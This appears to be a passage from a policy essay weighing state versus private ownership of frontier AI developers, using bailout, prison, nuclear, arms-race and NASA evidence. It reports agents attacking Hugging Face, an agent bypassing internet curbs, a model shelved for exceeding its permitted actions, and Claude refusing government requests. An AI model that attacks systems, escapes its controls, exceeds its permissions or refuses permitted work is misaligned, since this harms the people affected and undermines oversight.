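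On 12 November the same task force urged federal agencies to be more lenient after cyberattacks. Press accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for organisations whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI attack. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Washington think tank's newsletter, mentions at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg report, presents the advice as a way to get AI companies themselves to report incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer go further, claiming that the advice protects developers from damages after attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

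That last claim goes too far. The advice concerned enforcement by regulators, for a limited period and in return for information, and it would not stop a hospital from suing a developer whose model had attacked it. If the leniency extends to developers, it slightly reduces what they stand to lose from an accident, but it could also bring more accidents to light. The timing may be more worrying for testing, because the task force moved from threats to leniency in five weeks. A developer that watched this happen might reasonably doubt that the government would stay firm after a much larger accident.

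It is also unclear how much liability AI developers would need to be rescued from. Eastland found that courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes harm on its own, and both the developer and the customer who deployed the agent influence what it does. If courts put most of the blame on customers, developers will have little to lose from an accident, even without a bailout.

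### Promises to refuse

Some members of Congress want to rule out a rescue before anyone asks for one. On 29 October 2026, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar, with 11 other Democrats, introduced a House resolution against bailing out AI companies, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). In November, Senator Adam Schiff wrote in the Wall Street Journal, "We won't bail them out," and he planned a similar resolution in the Senate.

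The House resolution is non-binding, and even a binding law could be repealed in an emergency. The resolution is also about financial collapse. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* quotes the draft, which would have Congress refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to firms failing because of stress in the AI market. That wording might not cover a developer bankrupted by lawsuits after an accident.

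The resolutions could still make a large cash rescue harder. Congress controls federal spending, a new Democratic majority takes its seats in January 2027, and members who have voted against a bailout would find it embarrassing to approve one a year later. But the White House helped Nvidia without money from Congress, and it could exert the same kind of pressure again.

The campaign is also ambiguous evidence, because few people would bother to oppose a rescue they thought would never happen. The administration has denied that there is a problem more often than it has repeated Sacks's denial, and believing that no rescue will be needed does not commit an official to refusing one. Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble?* reports that in late November Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett dismissed comparisons with the dot-com bubble and said that AI companies were "printing money".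 Anthropic's prospectus gives a more mixed picture, with $6.6 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026 but an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion.

### What borrowing costs can show

Investors who lend to AI companies risk their own money, so the interest they charge may be a better guide to the chance of a rescue than speeches. Economists use this idea to measure implicit guarantees in banking. One method uses credit ratings. A rating agency may rate a bank first on its own and then with likely government support, and the difference is called the uplift. Suppose a bank would be rated BBB alone but is rated A with support, and A-rated banks borrow at half a percentage point less than BBB-rated ones. If the bank has $100 billion of debt, the expectation of a rescue saves it $500 million a year.

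The other common method is to compare directly the interest paid by large and small banks with similar capital, profits and loans. If the large banks pay less, some of the gap may reflect a guarantee, but investors also accept lower interest on large banks' bonds because those bonds are easier to sell. The effect of a guarantee is easier to isolate after a sudden change in policy, such as the end of the German guarantees.

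The available figures for AI are raw market prices, which do not isolate the effect of a government guarantee. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that Nvidia backs, has about $50 billion in debt. In late 2026, insuring that debt against default cost 1,314 basis points, or about $1.3 million a year to protect $10 million, according to a Reuters report that Horowitz cites. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a standard assumption, the price implies roughly a one in five chance of default within a year. The true chance is probably lower, since sellers also charge for taking the risk. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt also reached a record.

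These prices would be hard to explain if investors firmly believed the government would repay CoreWeave's lenders. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because CoreWeave owns data centres that a new owner could keep running, so the government would have little reason to save the company itself.

Economists could apply the methods used to study banks to AI developers, but they would struggle to find developers that investors don't expect the government to save. The country has only a handful of frontier developers, and investors who expect a rescue for one may expect it for the others. Some also belong to large, profitable companies that can borrow cheaply without government backing. A study could instead examine whether AI companies' borrowing costs fell when Trump intervened at Nvidia, though lenders may have been responding to Huang's return.

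Even a good estimate would show only whether lenders expect to be repaid, while the incentive to test depends more on whether the developer expects to escape the cost of an accident. Share prices after an accident might be a better measure. If a model did $10 billion of damage and its developer lost only $1 billion in market value, investors would evidently not expect the developer to pay the full cost, but the reason could be either weak liability law or an expected rescue.

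The managers who set the testing budget may also disagree with investors about how likely a rescue is, and their estimate can change the budget considerably. In the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion at stake, managers who saw a 10% chance of a full rescue would cut spending on testing by only $5 million, compared with $35 million if they saw a 50% chance.

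## What changes when managers do not work for profit

The head of a public laboratory does not usually receive a share of its profits, so skipping a month of tests would not make them richer. The owners of a private developer would keep whatever the shorter testing saved or earned. The strongest argument for state ownership rests on this difference, but without a share of the profits, the public manager also has little reason to invent better tests.

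### What an owner gains by cutting quality

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so. Their main example is prisons. A contract with a prison company can fix the number of meals, but it can't specify how guards should behave in every fight. The company can therefore save money in ways that make the prison worse without breaking the contract. Economists call an aspect of quality non-contractible when nobody can define and check it well enough to enforce it by contract.

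In the model, one manager runs the prison and can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Effort e on costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to society. Effort i on quality brings an improvement worth β(i), net of the improvement's cost. The manager adds effort until the last dollar's worth earns them one dollar. In the conditions below, c′, b′ and β′ are the effects of one more dollar of effort.

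| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)·[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)·β′(i) = 1 |

A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. The owner therefore ignores the damage b when deciding how much to cut, and cuts too much. To profit from a better prison, the owner has to persuade the government to pay more for it. By assumption, the owner gets only half of the resulting gain, and so does too little to improve quality.

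A public manager needs the government's approval both to cut costs and to make improvements. Since the government takes the damage into account, the manager gains nothing by proposing a saving that does more harm than good. But the manager also receives at most half of any gain, and less if the government could replace them and still use their idea. The manager's share is λ/2, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the idea's value that would be lost without this manager. If λ is 0.5, the manager gets a quarter of the gain. Public managers therefore do too little to cut costs or make improvements.

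### Which tests a contract can specify

A government could require part of AI testing through a contract or a regulation, which Hart and colleagues treat as much the same thing. It could require a developer to run a fixed set of evaluations, such as the ExploitGym cyber tests, and hand over the logs. An inspector could check all of this, so who owns the developer matters little for this part of testing.

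The search for unknown failures is much harder to specify. A contract can demand 1,000 hours of attacks on a model's safeguards, but the developer can assign inexperienced staff who mostly repeat old jailbreaks, and nobody can list the faults they should have found. Prison contracts have a similar weakness. The American Correctional Association's standards require 120 hours of training in a guard's first year but say little about its quality. The contract for an immigrant detention centre in New Jersey allowed its operator, ESMOR, to hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training rules, and the government had not enforced them, so better drafting would have solved only part of the problem.

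A developer's response to an ambiguous result is perhaps the hardest thing to specify. A rule can forbid releasing a model that scores above a threshold, but it can't easily settle what should happen when the experts disagree, as Anthropic's chemists did. The developer could spend six more weeks investigating, or decide that the evidence is weak and release the model. The quicker decision may be correct, but it also saves money and breaks no rule.

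There is little evidence that private prisons exploit such gaps. In a 15-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly, and the private prison may have recorded injuries more fully. Hart and colleagues found no systematic evidence either way.

### When each form of ownership does better

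In this model, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. The figures below illustrate why, assuming that each dollar saved does a fixed amount of damage and that effort has diminishing returns, with c(e) = 2√(10e) and β(i) = 2√(gi), in millions of dollars. Here g is the most that better testing could be worth to society after subtracting the cost of the effort.

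| Damage for each dollar saved | Most that better testing could be worth (g) | Public manager's share of gains | Net gain to society, private owner | Net gain to society, public manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $10m | 25% | $13.5m | $7.2m |
| 90 cents | $10m | 25% | −$0.5m | $4.4m |
| 90 cents | $40m | 25% | $22.0m | $17.5m |
| 90 cents | $40m | 50% | $22.0m | $30.1m |

Private ownership works better than public ownership when cost-cutting does little damage. It can also work better when the damage is large, if new ideas could bring large gains and public managers have little reason to look for them. Public ownership works better when cost-cutting is very damaging and either new ideas matter little or public managers are nearly as keen as private ones to find them.

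Hart and colleagues assume that saving a dollar never does more than a dollar of damage. AI testing may not fit that assumption. In the earlier example, a guarantee for half of the developer's losses added about seven dollars of expected harm for each dollar saved on testing. A government owner that understood this would not make that cut. If AI accidents resemble that example, the case for public ownership is stronger for frontier AI than for prisons.

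But private owners in the model bear none of the damage, so they look more careless than AI developers probably are. A developer can lose lawsuits and customers. Hart and colleagues point out that private firms have the right incentives if buyers can judge quality and choose between competing suppliers. A business can tell whether an AI agent deletes its files, and switch to another developer if it does. The business has much less reason to find out whether the agent would help a stranger make a weapon, because others would bear most of that harm.

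The private owner's advantage in finding improvements may also be smaller in AI than in prisons. In the model, the government pays a private prison's owner half the value of an improvement. Few customers would pay extra for a better way to detect biological risks, so a private developer may have little more reason than a public laboratory to invent one, unless it fears lawsuits or stricter regulation.

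Hart and colleagues apply their reasoning to several other services. They favour private firms for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and new designs are very valuable. They favour government employees for foreign policy, because a contractor could demand more money each time the government changed its mind. Frontier AI partly resembles both, because developers compete to build better models, but safety tests have to change whenever somebody discovers a new kind of attack. This may be an argument for private development with public testing.

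All of this assumes that the government acts for society as a whole. Hart and colleagues show that corrupt politicians may privatise too much, because private firms will pay larger bribes, while politicians who want to reward public employees may privatise too little. A laboratory with too many testers might find more faults, but at an excessive cost. A government in a hurry to beat another country could approve the cuts that the model predicts it would refuse.

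### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Paying public managers a fixed salary has another possible advantage, since it gives them no financial reason to neglect work that is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. Performance pay in such jobs makes people work harder, but it can also shift their time toward what is measured. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher was caught giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

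Suppose the staff of a public laboratory can spend their time raising the model's benchmark scores or searching for unknown failures, and find both equally tiring. If an hour on benchmarks earns them more extra pay than an hour of searching, they do best to spend every hour on benchmarks. The ministry can't raise the reward for searching very far, because it can't see how well they searched. If it pays for each fault found, their income will depend heavily on luck and they may report many trivial faults. The ministry may therefore do best to pay a fixed salary, with no bonus for either task, and tell staff how to divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the work accurately.

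State ownership doesn't guarantee such weak incentives. If a ministry bases a laboratory's budget and promotions on its benchmark ranking, the laboratory's staff have much the same reason to neglect testing as they would with a cash bonus. That laboratory might test less than a private developer whose customers leave when its models misbehave.

A private developer judged on revenue has a similar problem, because accountants measure its sales every quarter but nobody measures the accidents that testing prevented. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A manager paid by revenue would soon notice the sales lost if testing delayed a release by three months.

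Compulsory safety tests can also distort effort. If a regulator heavily penalises developers for failing a fixed set of evaluations, they may move staff from searching for unknown failures to passing those evaluations. The requirement could still be worthwhile, particularly for a developer that would otherwise do neither.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger rewards for the first job. A developer could pay its engineers bonuses for better models and pay its testers a salary that doesn't depend on the launch date. It could also forbid work on the launch until testing has finished, since removing a competing task can protect testing without anyone having to measure it. But someone still has to weigh lost revenue against an uncertain danger when deciding on release, and a developer can't split that decision between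 two jobs.

Private companies can also weaken the profit motive at the top. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes and that a trust elects four of its seven directors. Public shareholders would therefore struggle to force the company to release a model early. But the founders still have a lot of money at stake. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the flotation, though they have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their holdings.

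### American reactors under new owners

The sale of American nuclear reactors to more commercial owners is a test of whether the profit motive always harms safety. For about four decades, regulated utilities owned all the country's power reactors, and their profits depended little on how efficiently the reactors ran. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

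Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. For example, if incidents fell from ten to six a year at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be two fewer incidents a year. This method controls for lasting differences between the plants and for industry-wide trends, but it can mislead if the sold reactors were already improving faster before the sale.

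Hausman measured safety in several ways and found that it improved after the sales, and that the reactors also generated more electricity. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Either result counts against the simple view that a stronger profit motive makes a dangerous industry less safe.

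The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. According to an earlier abstract of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, supporters of the sales predicted that companies would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. Good maintenance could therefore raise both safety and profits. This fits the prison model, in which private owners have stronger reasons both to make improvements and to cut costs.

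The study does not directly compare private with state ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies with regulated prices. The buyers often ran several reactors, so experience may explain some of the improvement. Federal safety inspectors oversaw both groups, and a commercial owner without inspectors might have behaved differently. No American reactor melted down in these years, so the results concern smaller problems and can't show whether the sales changed the chance of a catastrophe.

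Some AI failures resemble a reactor shutdown because they quickly lose the developer money. An agent that ignores instructions annoys paying customers, so a developer seeking profit has a good reason to look for that kind of fault. A model that gives useful advice to one terrorist among millions of users may cost its developer nothing until an attack happens, and perhaps not much even then. The reactor evidence is therefore more reassuring about unreliable agents than about dangerous advice.

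### What OpenAI gave up

Private developers did accept some delay for safety in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a breach described in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

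Both pauses came after failures, when OpenAI had to fix its controls and outsiders were already watching. They show that a private developer will accept some delay once a danger is obvious, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so because of an uncertain test result.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to pre-deployment testing. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and gave up early sales because of its own tests.

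The delay may have cost OpenAI little, since it could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Many business customers would refuse an agent that exceeded its instructions, so releasing it might have cost OpenAI more than waiting. OpenAI also had no public shareholders to reassure about the delay, and Yeni Safak reports that the company planned to put off its stock-market listing until 2027. The decision is good evidence that a private developer will act on a bad test result when the fault also threatens its business.

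### What a delay would cost Anthropic

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. If a three-month delay lost it a tenth of one quarter's revenue, the cost would be about $1.7 billion, far more than the testing budgets in the earlier examples. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the delay removed a 2% chance of an accident. A developer with $20 billion at stake would avoid an expected loss of only $400 million, so it would lose money by waiting. A government that counted the full $100 billion of harm would avoid an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should accept the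 delay. A public owner could therefore sensibly wait when a private one would not.

Anthropic can afford a delay of that size. The Tech Portal reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. But it has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

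Earlier reports gave lower totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that one estimate, $518 billion over a decade, came from a confidential draft and that another, $807 billion, included spending that might never happen. Anthropic had to pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it used the computers, but that percentage may not apply to the newer total.

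These commitments give Anthropic a reason not to delay a release if the lost revenue could leave it unable to pay. They don't change how much revenue a delay would lose, because Anthropic owes the fixed payments whether it releases a model in March or June. An opinion article in Common Dreams is therefore only partly right that they create a powerful incentive against any pause. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that five of Anthropic's largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment, about one and a half times its third-quarter sales pace. If sales grow too slowly, Anthropic could find a delay much harder to afford in a few years than it would now.

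A pause in training might raise revenue at first. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, who wanted more capacity than it could supply. During a pause, it could have used some of the idle training computers to sell them more use of its existing models. It would lose revenue later, when rivals had better models to sell.

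That cost could rise quickly as the delay lengthens. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are about four months behind those that companies keep private. If a developer released nothing for four months, customers might start comparing its best product with a free alternative.

Anthropic's prospectus expresses less confidence than Amodei's promise. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

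According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. A private developer that waited a year while its competitors continued could lose much of its business.

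## National goals, rivalry and release dates

Government ministers may fear another country's lead in AI more than a company fears losing sales, and they may want a model early for their own armed forces. But they also have reason to hold a model back, because foreign spies or criminals could use it to attack the country's computers.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

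Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that nobody knows how capable any of them is. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

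s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete precaution if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and both μ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams had an e of only 0.5, they would take full precautions.

In practice, AI developers know a good deal about one another, since they publish benchmark scores and sell access to their models. When every team knows every capability, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, Δ, and it chooses a level of Δ/e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.6, it chooses 0.5. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own precautions to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win is worth just as much to the second team, since it has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would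 overtake it.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages show that evenly matched teams who dread each other's success take the most risk. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure Δ or e for real developers.

Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, and μ and e again equal to 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows both teams' capabilities. This is a problem for pre-deployment testing, because a developer that publishes its capability evaluations also shows its rivals how close they are to it.

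In the model, one team wins and the race then ends. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the race may have no finishing line and that coming first may not be worth much, since a company that follows the leader can learn from its research and mistakes. If so, developers have less reason to give up safety for speed.

### When the racer is a state

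A state can differ from a company in how much it fears a rival's success and how much it fears a disaster. In the model, e is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured relative to winning. This ratio is therefore higher for a state that worries more about its rival and lower for one that worries more about a disaster.

The invented figures below illustrate this for two identical contestants who do not know each other's capabilities, when μ is 1. As in the earlier examples, the accident causes $100 billion of harm.

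| Contestants | Winning | Rival's success | Disaster | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that bear a fifth of the harm | +$50bn | $0 | −$20bn | 0.71 | 30% |
| Governments that count all the harm | +$50bn | $0 | −$100bn | 0.33 | 0% |
| Governments that also dread the rival's success | +$50bn | −$80bn | −$100bn | 0.87 | 42% |

A government that counts all the harm from an accident is more careful than a company unless it values the damage from a rival's success at more than about $57 billion. Above that level, it takes more risk than the company, even though it cares far more about an accident.

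Two governments might also agree, openly or tacitly, to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and that both lose everything if a disaster happens. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their models' capabilities slightly exceed what safety measures can handle, but race if they far exceed it. Pausing would be easier to sustain if the firms took some of society's losses into account, as a responsible government would.

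For a pause to hold, each side has to believe that the other has paused too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Governments are good at hiding weapons programmes, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will make AI development more secretive. A race model from the policy institute RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries find a way to coordinate.

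Officials can also wrongly believe they are in a race. According to the essay *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided in 1942 not to build its own Manhattan Project, but the American one ran until 1945. The United States also built up its long-range missiles from 1957 to 1962 to close a perceived gap with the Soviet Union, even though the Soviets decided against such a build-up in 1958. A government that makes the same mistake about a foreign AI programme might cut testing to beat a rival that is not racing.

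### Merging the domestic developers

A government that took over all its country's leading developers could combine them into one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Suppose four domestic developers and one foreign developer are racing without knowing each other's capabilities, with e = 0.4 and μ = 1. The chance of disaster is then 50%. If the four domestic developers merge, only two teams remain, and both take full precautions.

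The merger may also turn a commercial contest into one between governments. If hostility between the teams, e, then rises to 1, the chance of disaster returns to 50%. In this version of the model, that chance depends only on the product of e and the number of teams, n, so a merger that cuts the number of teams from five to two does not reduce the risk if it makes them two and a half times as hostile.

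When capabilities are public, the benefit of the merger depends on which developer was in second place. If a domestic rival was just behind the leader and the foreign developer was far behind both, the merger removes the pressure to hurry. With an e of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers the chance of disaster from 90% to 40%. If the foreign developer was already second, the merger helps only if the combined laboratory moves further ahead, and it could instead fall back. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and slow down, even with privileged access to state computing.

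Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which more teams make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. When capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does (μ = 5, e = 0.5), the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This exception probably matters little for AI developers, because they can see one another's products.

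A merger also leaves some reasons to rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the causes of racing into impatience, competition for first place, and the danger each developer creates for others. Merging the domestic developers ends the competition between them, but a minister facing an election in six months may be more impatient than the companies' owners were.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some competing developers may release too late rather than too early, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experience. A single developer would have no rivals to wait for, so it might release some models sooner. The government would also find it harder to let that developer fail, because no other domestic developer could take its place.

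### Speed and safety from the same budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the number of competitors in a different way. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

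The paper's main result is that splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

For example, suppose five equal firms are competing to build AGI for a prize of $100 billion, and building it has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost every firm $100 billion. Even a firm that was sure to win would expect to lose $20 billion, so all five would prefer that nobody build AGI. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose $60 billion if another firm builds it. Staying in gives it a one in five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, which is worth $8 billion and reduces its expected loss to $52 billion.

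Whether state backing helps depends on the same critical point. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has enough for both speed and safety. When there are many firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Government loans to three developers might therefore have the opposite effect on safety from the same loans to fifteen.

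Cautious public entry, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call it, is the policy that bears most directly on state ownership. A government project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more careful. In their model, firms slow down when a competitor credibly commits to slowing down. They claim only that public entry helps in some environments, and they assume that the public project really is cautious. A government project started to beat another country would only add a competitor.

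### NASA's launch dates

NASA, the US government's space agency, has no shareholders and could not profit from launching a space shuttle early. It still went ahead with two launches despite evidence of a serious fault, and both crews died.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found plenty of earlier evidence of problems with this joint. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint had opened when its designers expected it to tighten. The seals had suffered heat damage on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above.

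The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers discussed it privately and withdrew it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had gone against their own engineers to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the objection.

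NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to fly 24 a year by 1990. The commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident found that the country's dependence on the shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often. It found no evidence for rumours that people outside NASA had pushed for a launch that day. A national goal can therefore weaken safety checks even if no politician orders a particular launch.

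Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come loose on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because all those shuttles had returned, managers had begun to treat foam loss as routine maintenance.

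While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer tool whose test data came from fragments hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit the wing. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

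Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA was again behind schedule. It had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The accident board concluded that the deadline may well have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, though schedule pressure was only one of several causes. The shuttle programme also funded the safety staff who checked it, so the board recommended a separate engineering authority with its own budget.

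The aftermath of the two accidents is better evidence for state ownership. NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months after Challenger and for more than 29 months after Columbia. A company that earned all its income from shuttle flights would probably have resumed them much sooner or gone bankrupt. A state-owned AI developer could similarly survive a very long pause, although NASA paused only after people had died.

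### How a model release differs

The two inquiries studied disasters, so their findings are limited evidence of how often NASA put safety first. Columbia's last flight was the shuttle programme's 113th. NASA had postponed many launches because of technical faults or bad weather, and it had postponed Challenger's last launch several times. A fair judgement of public managers would also count those delays.

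The danger was also clearer at NASA. Thiokol's engineers were worried about a particular seal at a particular temperature, and everyone knew who would die if it failed. A team testing an AI model often does not know which fault it is looking for, and most of the possible victims are strangers. Managers at a state AI laboratory might therefore be even less careful than managers who risked the lives of colleagues they knew.

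Unlike NASA's shuttle launches, model releases can happen in stages. A developer can give a model to 20 companies, watch how they use it and then decide whether to release it more widely. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. These options make early mistakes less harmful, unless the developer has published the model for anyone to download or the harm happens before anyone notices.

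Before both shuttle accidents, NASA was trying to meet targets for a national programme. Foreign rivalry was not the main pressure, and no competitor was about to release a better product. NASA's record is therefore better evidence about public deadlines than about an AI race between countries.

### A penalty and a delay in 2026

In 2026, the US government put pressure on Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use its model Claude, not over safety testing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)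 explains that this allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that, under this law, the Pentagon's reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough, even if Anthropic meant no harm. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

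The penalty could still affect testing indirectly. In a court filing on 20 October, 17 former national security officials argued that companies can't promise safe products if they may be penalized for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. The court's evidence included cases where Claude refused requests from government researchers. Developers might therefore worry that a system card recording many refusals could count against them. There is no evidence so far that any developer has tested less for this reason, and a military that fears an unreliable model also has reason to want more tests.

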